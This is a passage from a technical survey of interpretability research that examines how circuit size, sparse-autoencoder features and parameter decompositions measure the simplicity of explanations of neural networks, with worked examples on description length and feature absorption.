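| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70 per cent faithfulness the ordinary network needs fewer edges than the adversarially trained one, but at 95 per cent it needs eight times as many. Where the two tie, there may be small differences that Elimadi missed by testing only certain sizes. The advantage at high faithfulness also appeared in the other adversarially trained networks that met the study's entry tests, and with a second set of training text. Elimadi counts something as a circuit only if its faithfulness is at least 85 per cent, and under that rule the adversarially trained network never needs more edges than the ordinary one. But the 85 per cent threshold is a convention, and Wang and colleagues' circuit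 would barely exceed it.

### What replaces an ablated component

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with another value, which can be zero, an average or the value from another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the replacement value as one of six choices in the design of an ablation test, and finds that no two of seven earlier studies made the same six choices.

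They then retested the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues had got their figure of 87 per cent by ablating whole heads, using average values and treating each position in the sentence separately. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, while using values from other prompts or ablating at every position tended to lower it. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network does, and others gave scores below zero, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. Researchers use these scores to decide which components to include, so a different test could have led to a circuit of a different size.

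A toy network shows how the choice of ablation can change which components belong to a circuit. Its weights come from a short program that computes, at each position in a string, what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries the characters' positions, which are the same in every string. Overwriting that edge with its value on another string therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. If researchers set the edge to zero instead, the network loses the positions, and the edge counts as indispensable. Both results are correct, because overwriting tests only for information that varies between inputs, while zeroing tests for everything the edge carries. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object circuit, the question is whether to explain how the network comes to output a name at all, or only how it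 selects between the names.

The choice of prompts matters in the same way. ACDC found its nine heads using 50 sentences from a single template, whereas Wang and colleagues used 15 templates. The circuit's 87 per cent score on those templates is an average. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scores consistently higher when the subject comes first in the sentence than when the indirect object does, and that the middle half of the scores for individual prompts can span 50 percentage points. A circuit that had to be faithful on every prompt would probably need more parts. Wang and colleagues also built sentences that mention Mary twice, on which GPT-2 small prefers "John" 23 per cent of the time. On these sentences, some heads in the circuit attend to words that the original explanation did not need to cover.

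### Scoring many sizes at once

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark avoids choosing a threshold. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ask each circuit-finding method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges up to all of them. For each circuit C they compute

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit with f = 0 recovers none of the behaviour, and one with f = 1 matches the full network. They then plot f against k, the share of edges kept, and take two areas:

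CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A high CPR means that the method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD means that its circuits reproduce the network's behavior, including the effects of any components that hurt performance. GPT-2 small has two such heads, which make the correct name less likely. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that finding harmful components can worsen a method's CMD, because those with large effects are added early, while the circuits are still small, and this lowers f.

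To compare circuits built from different units, Mueller and colleagues convert everything to edges. A node counts as all its outgoing edges, and a tenth of a component's neurons counts as a tenth of those edges. This conversion affects the results. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the better of two methods that select whole nodes had a CMD of 0.27, worse than the 0.03 of a comparable method that selects edges. Random selection had 0.75. Mueller and colleagues think node circuits do badly because each node counts as so many edges. The same circuits might look small if counted in nodes. The organisers of a 2025 competition still used both of the benchmark's scores and its edge count, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

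The areas also give little weight to small circuits. Suppose one method's circuits recover nothing until they contain 1 per cent of the edges and are perfect from then on, while another method's circuits need 10 per cent. With the benchmark's ten circuit sizes, their CMD scores are about 0.007 and 0.074. This tenfold difference in size changes the score by less than a tenth of the score for random selection. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent of the edges is about 325, so most circuits that a person could hope to read fall in the part of the curve that hardly affects the score.

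The area under the faithfulness curve and the number of edges needed to reach a threshold can also rank networks differently. In Elimadi's experiment, the area was 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, although the ordinary network needed eight times as many edges to reach 95 per cent. Mueller and colleagues present their scores as a way to compare methods, and say that their treatment of minimality is useful mainly for relative comparisons.

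### Training a network to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network instead of the search. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

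They tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the network had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep both the errors and the number of active nodes low. A node that was switched off stayed at its average activation over the training data. They kept the smallest set of nodes that reached a fixed loss on the task, and measured the circuit's size by counting its edges. Each edge is a single non-zero weight, a much finer unit than the edges in GPT-2 small.

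The circuits in a sparse network were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with the same overall loss on Python code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues ablated the nodes in their circuits and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the tasks collapsed.

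At a fixed total number of weights, making a network sparser by setting more of them to zero shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights has both smaller circuits and a lower loss. But sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

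Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To check that small circuits were also understandable, they spent about a working day studying each of three circuits. One of these, with four edges, computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense networks of similar ability. The correct prediction is better evidence that they understood the circuit than its small number of edges is.

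### Grouping nodes by hand

Circuits in large models have too many parts to read even after pruning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attribution graphs, each of which covers one prompt. The nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, taken from a substitute that the researchers train to imitate the model's MLPs, and the edges show how much each feature adds to later ones. To make a graph readable, the researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, called supernodes, and label each one. When the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one group is labelled "Texas" and another "say a capital".

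Grouping features reduces the number of nodes in the diagram without removing anything from the network. Suppose we sort 60 features into six groups. The diagram now has six nodes, but the complexity has moved into the group labels. Specifying each feature's group takes 60 × log2 6, or about 155 bits, and the features in one group may respond to different things.

Grouping components makes an explanation simpler only if the members of each group follow a common rule. In the six-neuron network they do, and "pass x through unchanged" exactly describes what the group active for positive x does. A label like "Texas" is less precise, so a reader has to look at the features one by one to learn what it covers.

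Experiments can test whether two components can be treated as one. In the nested-list circuit, Gao and colleagues noticed that two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to one channel, and wanted to merge them. They warn that such merging can hide cases where several features share the same neurons, so they replaced the later layer's signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier one and measured the loss on ordinary code. The loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the later layer's signal, so most of that signal repeated the earlier one.

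### Why nobody can certify the smallest circuit

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43, so nobody can try them all. Pruning one component at a time is quick, but it can leave a circuit much larger than the smallest one. For example, four neurons might contribute 7, −3, −4 and 5 to an output of 5. Ablating any one of them changes the output by at least 3, so all four look necessary. But the first three add up to zero, so the fourth alone gives the right output.

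The general problem is to find the largest group of neurons whose contributions cancel. Even deciding whether any such group exists is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that finding a smallest circuit in a multi-layer perceptron is intractable. It also proves that many versions of the problem stay intractable when features of the network or circuit are kept small, and that several kinds of approximation are intractable too. Some weaker goals are feasible, such as finding a circuit with at least one component that it provably cannot do without. Removing components in any fixed order until the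 behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back, produces such a circuit.

These worst-case results do not show that the circuits in any particular language model are hard to find, and a clever search may often come close to the smallest circuit. But researchers have no general way to tell when it has, so a reported circuit size is an upper bound, as a measured description length is. At every level of loss, Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits by training switches than by ranking nodes by estimated importance, but the trained switches still left in some nodes that the researchers could remove by hand. Their 16-fold ratio compares two upper bounds, so if the search works less well on dense networks, part of the gap comes from the search. The smallest circuit also need not be unique, since several circuits can fit one behaviour.

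### Components that are not equally simple

The main objection to counting components is that each counts as one, however complicated it is. An attention head in GPT-2 small contains about 200,000 weights, so the 26-head circuit contains about 5 million. The string-closing circuit has nine edges, each a single weight, so comparing 26 with 9 is almost no help in judging which explanation is simpler.

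A count also leaves out the pattern of the wiring. Describing an arbitrary set of 1,041 edges from the 33,000 in GPT-2 small would take about 6,700 bits. But Conmy and colleagues generated their 1,041 edges by a rule that connects every head in one class to every head in the next. Naming the 26 heads and their classes takes about 170 bits, and specifying which classes feed which adds at most a few hundred more. An irregular circuit with half as many edges could easily need a longer description than this one.

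Gao and colleagues found some evidence that when a circuit has fewer parts, each part can be more complex. They replaced each node's activation with a switch between two values and checked how well the network still did its tasks. A node that can be replaced this way is easier to explain, because we only have to describe when it is on. Among networks with the same total number of weights, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits, but their nodes were generally harder to replace with switches. The trend was noisy, and some of the nodes that were hard to replace were still understandable. One such node takes three values, for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

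Defenders of counting can reply that counts are at least comparable when the units are alike. Gao and colleagues compared single weights with single weights, on the same tasks and at the same loss, and Elimadi's two networks have identical architectures. If anything, a weight in a dense network is the more complicated unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the non-zero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense networks. If so, the 16-fold ratio understates the difference. The reply does not extend to units that researchers define themselves, such as dictionary features and parameter components, because their number and content depend on how researchers built the set. Even single weights are alike only for a given task, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute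 differently to each.

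## Why can a sparser description be a longer one?

Researchers who count dictionary features must first build the dictionary, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and choose how many features it will hold. A larger dictionary can describe each input with fewer active features, but specifying which features are active takes more bits.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let x be the activations at one place in the network, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token. The autoencoder computes

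f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder first gives each feature in the dictionary an activation, and the function σ sets most of these to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, by its activation and adds up the results. The sum, x̂, should be close to x. There are usually many more features than numbers in x.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write (leaving out an optional extra term) as

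‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. The obvious penalty is L0, the number of active features, but L0 changes only in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. Early autoencoders instead used L1, the sum of the activations. But L1 also shrinks the activations of features that should be active, which worsens the reconstruction. Many newer designs control the number of active features directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

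Researchers want features that people can understand. They can't easily train for that, because human ratings are slow to collect and provide no gradient. L0 is easy to compute, and lowering it may help because language models seem to represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions, with only a few concepts present at any one token. An autoencoder that has to use few features might therefore find those concepts. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting L0 against reconstruction error, and treat lower as better on both axes.

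### Sending activations to a friend

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, replace L0 with the length of a message. Suppose we want to send a network's activations to a friend, within some allowed error. We send the autoencoder's feature activations, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild x. For each active feature, the message has to say which of the D features it is, which takes log2 D bits, and how active it is, which takes B bits. The length is at most about

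L0 × (B + log2 D)

They compare three ways of describing GPT-2's activations with B = 7.

| Description | Numbers sent | Bits for each | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 7 | 5,376 |
| Autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 7 + 14.6 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible input | 1 | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The last row is the sparsest description possible. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the autoencoders work on texts of 128 tokens, so this dictionary needs 50,257^128 features, and identifying one takes 1,999 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its own formula gives 2,006. The printed figure is 7 × 1,999, so the paper seems to have multiplied the two terms by mistake instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but the extreme dictionary's description is about 1.4 times as long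 rather than ten times. The comparison also slightly favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction misses 7 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active feature. With 50,000 features, L0 would have to fall from 65 to about 62 to keep the message at 1,405 bits. If it fell only to 63, the description would be sparser but about 20 bits longer. Something similar happens in GPT-2 autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained. Going from 24,576 features to 49,152 lowered L0 from 42.9 to 42.4, but at 7 bits per activation the formula gives 958 bits instead of 926. The longer description was also more accurate, with an error of 1.21 instead of 1.33.

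The formula is only an upper bound, because it includes the bits that specify the order of the active features, which the friend doesn't need. For 65 features, leaving out the order saves about 300 bits.

### The price of the dictionary

These figures assume that the friend already has the decoder. Its 25,000 directions contain 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million in all, which take about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) include these bits by dividing them by the number of tokens the decoder is used for. For 100,000 tokens, the decoder adds 1,344 bits per token, which nearly doubles the message. For a million tokens it adds 134 bits, and for 300 million, the number on which Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 autoencoders, it adds less than half a bit. For fewer than about 34,000 tokens, sending the raw activations would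 take fewer bits.

The dictionary therefore adds a negligible number of bits per token if it stays the same size as the data grow, but not if it grows with them. Suppose we give each of the 300 million tokens its own feature. Identifying a feature takes 28 bits and its activation takes 7, so without the dictionary the message is 35 bits per token, 40 times shorter than the autoencoder's. But the dictionary is now a lookup table with one direction per token. Sending it takes 5,376 bits per token, exactly as many as sending the raw activations, so nothing has been compressed.

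### Two features or three

A large dictionary often has several narrow features where a small one has a single broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. Some splits draw a useful distinction, but others produce dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the unhelpful kind of splitting with two properties, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both are active when both properties are present. The other has three features that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Splitting lowers L0 if the properties ever occur together, because the combination needs one active feature instead of two.

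It does not always save bits. If a feature is active with probability p, and the only thing to send is whether it is active, the average cost is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Suppose each property occurs 10 per cent of the time.

| How often A and B occur together | Features | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | Three | 0.19 | 0.954 |
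| 9% | Two | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% | Three | 0.11 | 0.598 |

When properties A and B are independent, giving their combination its own feature makes the description sparser but longer. When they nearly always occur together, the extra feature saves more than a third of the bits. The descriptions with and without it are equally long when A and B occur together about 2.5 per cent of the time, but L0 is lower with the extra feature on both sides of that point.

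### Dots, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They set a limit on reconstruction error and trained autoencoders of different sizes and sparsities to meet it. They then rounded the activations as coarsely as that limit allowed, to about 5 bits each, and computed the description lengths.

Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had long descriptions because there were many activations to send. Their features were dots and small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 also had long descriptions, because it took many bits to say which features were active. Their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. A dictionary between these extremes had the shortest description, and its features were pen strokes that several digits share.

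Most people would have hoped for strokes, and minimising L0 alone would have led to the memorised digits. But the researchers judged the features by looking at samples of them and did not test whether anyone understood the strokes better than the memorised digits. Digits are also much simpler than a language model's activations and have an obvious right answer to compare with.

### Features with holes in them

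In language models, the pressure towards a low L0 causes a subtler problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, they studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". Instead, a feature specific to "short" was active, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, ablating the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling of the word. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

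Absorption lowers L0 because every "short" starts with S. Once the "short" feature also encodes the first letter, the "starts with S" feature can be inactive on that word without any loss of accuracy. But someone who looked only at examples where the "starts with S" feature was active would not know that it misses "short". Such a gap would matter a great deal in a feature that seemed to detect deception.

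Description length does not automatically prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy dataset where a general property appears in 25 per cent of inputs and a specific one in 5 per cent, always together with the general one. At these frequencies, the code with absorption takes fewer bits than the straightforward code. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a third code for such hierarchies, which is shorter than both. In this code, the sender first transmits whether the general property ("animal") is present and, only if it is, whether the specific one ("bird") is too.

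| Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each property | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| Absorption | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| General property first, then the specific one | 0.30 | 0.992 |

The hierarchical code is the shortest, but minimising L0 would not select it because the code with absorption is sparser. In this case, the shortest code also lets the general feature activate on every input it applies to.

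A heavy penalty on L0 can also have the opposite effect and merge specific concepts into a general one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang (2026) derives when this happens for k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, that are active together. Separate features add a total penalty of kλ. A single shared feature adds a penalty of only λ, but also an error of α² for each concept, where α measures what the shared direction leaves out. The shared feature therefore gives a lower total loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1). For three concepts and α = 0.5, this is true for any λ above 0.375.

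### No standard set of features

Leask and colleagues cast doubt on the earlier hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. They call such a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be broken down further, and their experiments gave evidence against all three properties.

They first moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Many features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others were variants of features it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary for GPT-2, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The parts it found across the dictionary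 resembled features from a smaller dictionary trained directly on the model, but they accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

Their example is a set of images that each show a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue. A small dictionary can have six features, three for shape and three for colour, with two active per image. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as "blue square". Only one is then active per image, so the larger dictionary has the lower L0.

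Which dictionary gives the shorter description in bits depends on the code. If all nine combinations are equally likely and we encode each feature separately, the six features take 5.51 bits per image and the nine combined features take 4.53. The nine take fewer bits, even though colour and shape are independent, because encoding the features separately wastes bits on impossible cases, such as an image that is both red and blue. A code that used the fact that every image has exactly one colour and one shape would take 3.17 bits with either dictionary. The six would then have the shorter total description only because their dictionary is smaller. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the separate features would need 200 directions and the combined features 10,000.

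Even with the same settings, training a sparse autoencoder again does not reliably give the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes this instability and argues that independent training runs should at least produce nearly the same dictionary. Until they do, a count of 40 active features on an input depends partly on the autoencoder and the run that produced it.

### Too few active features

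Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that most researchers set it too low. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder with L0 set to 11 recovered the true features. One with L0 set to 5 learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true features and held to the same L0. Researchers who compared dictionaries by plotting L0 against error would therefore reject the correct one.

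The same thing happens with features that tend not to occur together, except that the mixtures contain negative amounts. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a feature for Harry Potter.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of mixing in Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model. One sign is greater overlap between feature directions, which rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features also classified text best at an L0 of around 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The evidence for one correct value is weaker than in the artificial data, because the overlap in one Gemma layer stayed low over a wide range of L0. In the earlier first-letter experiments, the cleanest features came from autoencoders with an L0 between about 25 and 100.

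Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that description length cannot select L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because the comparison requires autoencoders with nearly equal errors. Fel and colleagues' version partly answers this objection by adding the bits needed to send the leftover error, down to a fixed tolerance, so a less accurate autoencoder has a longer message. This version still requires choosing a tolerance. Fel and colleagues chose theirs by checking how much error a vision model's activations could contain before the model got worse at tasks such as classification.

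### Dictionaries with structure

Researchers can build several levels of detail into one dictionary instead of searching for the right size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains a dictionary of 65,536 features so that the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The training loss adds up the five errors. Since the early features have to work without the later ones, an early "starts with S" feature can't stay inactive on the word "short" and leave a later "short" feature to represent the first letter.

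In Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active on average, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary one. It needed one feature per first letter, while the ordinary dictionary spread the information over three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70 per cent instead of 72), so it looks worse on the usual plot of L0 against error, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train.

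Nesting does not remove all the arbitrariness. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. Other designs arrange features in explicit trees, where a child can be active only when its parent is. Cao and Thai (2026), in *Tree SAE*, find that this rule alone often pairs features with unrelated meanings, so they add a condition on how the two features contribute to the reconstruction.

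Fel and colleagues group directions into blocks that are active or inactive as a whole. Suppose a dictionary has 24,576 directions and 60 are active. Specifying which 60 takes about 603 bits. If the directions come in 8,192 blocks of three, and 20 blocks are active, specifying the blocks takes about 199 bits. L0 is 60 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the saving. In DINOv3, a vision model, block dictionaries gave shorter descriptions than ordinary autoencoders, and blocks of two to four directions worked best. A block can represent something that varies continuously, such as the angle of a curve, which an ordinary dictionary would split into many features.

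### Understanding one feature at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues do not think a short code is enough for an explanation. They also require "independent additivity", which means that a reader can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the active features and e(z) is the explanation of z, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could check them all for interactions, so a reader needs to be able to understand each feature separately. Ordinary autoencoders allow this in one sense, because the decoder adds up the features' contributions. Trees allow it too if a reader takes each tree as a unit. A decoder that combines features in more complicated ways might give a shorter code, but the meaning of one feature could then depend on all the others.

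The two properties from the splitting example show how this can happen. When A and B each occur 10 per cent of the time and occur together 9 per cent of the time, separate features take 0.938 bits. We could instead send A and a second signal for whether B differs from A. The two differ only 2 per cent of the time, so this code takes 0.610 bits. But the second signal means "B is present" when A is absent and "B is absent" when A is present, so it has no meaning by itself. The three exclusive features take almost the same number of bits, 0.598, even though a reader can understand each of them alone.

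A decoder that adds up contributions can still have features that each mix several concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse an autoencoder with room for two features when the data contain three concepts. It could give the second and third concepts a feature each and leave out the first. Merging the first two into one feature gives a lower error than this whenever the second concept occurs more often with the first than without it. They also prove, for a simplified class of autoencoders, that if the most accurate autoencoder at a given L0 mixes concepts, one that doesn't mix them needs a higher L0 to match its accuracy.

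Their proof assumes that the concepts' directions are at right angles and that features are simple sums of concepts, and it measures length by L0 rather than in bits. For real models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores of how mixed the features are. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine such scores on autoencoders for Gemma. Their theory predicts that a true measure of mixing improves as the limits on L0 and error loosen, but none of the scores clearly did. The score based on a language model's descriptions of the features, which takes the most resources to compute, usually got worse.

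## Should the description cover activations, weights or the computation itself?

A dictionary of features describes a network's activations, which are the results of its calculations. A short description of the activations can leave out how the network used its weights to produce them. Some researchers therefore describe the weights instead, splitting them into simple parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. But a short description of the weights is not always a short description of what the network does with them.

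### Splitting the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers. If one component contains exactly the parts of the weights that store this fact, removing that component should change the output when the network needs the fact, but not otherwise.

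There are endless ways to split a list of numbers. Braun and colleagues look for three properties, which they derive from the minimum description length principle:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Requiring the components to add up to the network's weights is stricter than requiring behavioural faithfulness, because networks with different weights can give the same outputs. But it still allows some useless decompositions. The whole network could be a single component, so every input would need only one. Or each weight could be its own component, which would make the components very simple, but an input might need millions of them. The method has to find a decomposition between these extremes.

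For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then keeps the k components with the largest contributions, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and trains those components to reproduce the original output.

### Rank as a measure of simplicity

Braun and colleagues measure a component's simplicity by the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank one is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers v:

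P = u vᵀ

A rank-one matrix uvᵀ takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v and outputs that multiple of u. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has rank one, because the second row is three times the first. Changing the 6 to a 7 raises the rank to two.

A matrix of low rank also takes fewer numbers to write down. One with 3,072 rows and 768 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but if its rank is one, the 3,840 numbers in u and v are enough. The ideal simplicity penalty on an input x is

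Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

Here s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on x and 0 if not, and l runs over the network's matrices. A component that spans two layers therefore has its rank counted in both.

Like L0, rank provides no gradient, so Braun and colleagues train with a substitute. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices at right angles to each other, each with a strength called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of singular values above zero. The substitute raises each singular value to a power between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. With a power of 0.5, singular values of 1 and 0.01 give a total of 1.1, so a matrix that is almost rank one gets a total close to 1.

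The substitute penalty also falls when components get weaker, even if the rank stays the same. For example, reducing a strength from 1 to 0.81 lowers its penalty from 1 to 0.9. In a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, the method found five components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 per cent too small. Braun and colleagues suspect that this happens because the penalty conflicts with the need to match the outputs.

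### Learning which pieces an input needs

The first method scales badly because every component is as large as the whole network, and researchers must choose k in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead starts with rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix, so training no longer has to penalise rank. Researchers can later group pieces that tend to be active together into larger components.

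A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of each piece on each input, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece can shrink to nothing if g = 0 but stays whole if g = 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A separate penalty pushes every g towards 0, so a piece keeps a high importance only if the output depends on it. On the five-feature network, the pieces were within about 1 per cent of the right size.

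Bushnaq and colleagues then added to the middle of this network a matrix that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate a layer, could describe even this step with more and more features, each active less often. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues could have used 20 pieces for the matrix but used only two, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank two.

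The two methods gave different results on a network in which 50 neurons compute 100 functions of the form x + max(0, x). Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. The earlier method also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, while the later one treated it as a single component of rank 50. On an input that involves one function, the 100-way split of the second matrix looks much simpler because only one of its parts is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues still think this split is wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of k. Their own method produced a similar split when they set the penalty on importance too high, but then it reproduced the network's outputs poorly.

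### One made-up component per input

Testing random mixtures of removals can rule out false explanations that pass when every unneeded piece is removed at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere present a third method, gives an example of such an explanation. The example has a made-up component for each input, which produces the right output on that input by itself and is labelled unimportant on all others. One last component, labelled unimportant on every input, makes the total equal the real weights.

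The components now add up correctly, and each input needs only one of them. But they form a lookup table, which one can build without examining the network's internal steps and which doesn't help with new inputs.

A network with a single weight, which outputs 2x, shows how the lookup table fails the stricter test. For 1,000 inputs, the table has 1,000 components equal to 2 and a last one equal to −1,998, so that they sum to the original weight of 2. Any one of the thousand gives the right output alone. But leaving one of the others in place raises the weight to 4 and doubles the output, and leaving 500 others raises the weight to 1,002. A decomposition with one component equal to 2 passes because it has no unneeded components to leave in place.

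If the output must hold no matter which combination of unneeded components is removed, researchers can also merge explanations. When one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, a network built from both sets should still handle both inputs. The lookup table fails here too, because its components interfere with each other.

The requirement can make explanations longer. In the earlier example of four neurons, three of which cancel out, all four count as important under the stricter test because removing only one of those three changes the output.

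Fifty unneeded pieces can be present or absent in about 10^15 combinations, even without counting partial removals, so nobody can check them all. Random sampling tests typical combinations and can easily miss harmful ones. The third method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds an optimiser that searches for the removals that change the output most, and trains the pieces so that those removals also change it little.

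Requiring a decomposition to resist such a search fully would be too strict. In theoretical models that pack more circuits than neurons into a network, each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose there are 1,000 idle circuits, each adding either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total is usually around 0.3, positive or negative. An optimiser that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, which could ruin the output even if the decomposition correctly identifies every circuit.

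To evaluate a decomposition, the researchers make the optimiser apply the same removals to every input in a batch, so that it has to find systematic faults rather than fit the noise on one input. They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough, but suggest requiring it for the removals people are likely to make in practice. They also accept that the idle circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so leaving them out makes the description much shorter but a little less faithful to the network's internal steps.

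### Two mechanisms in one rank-one piece

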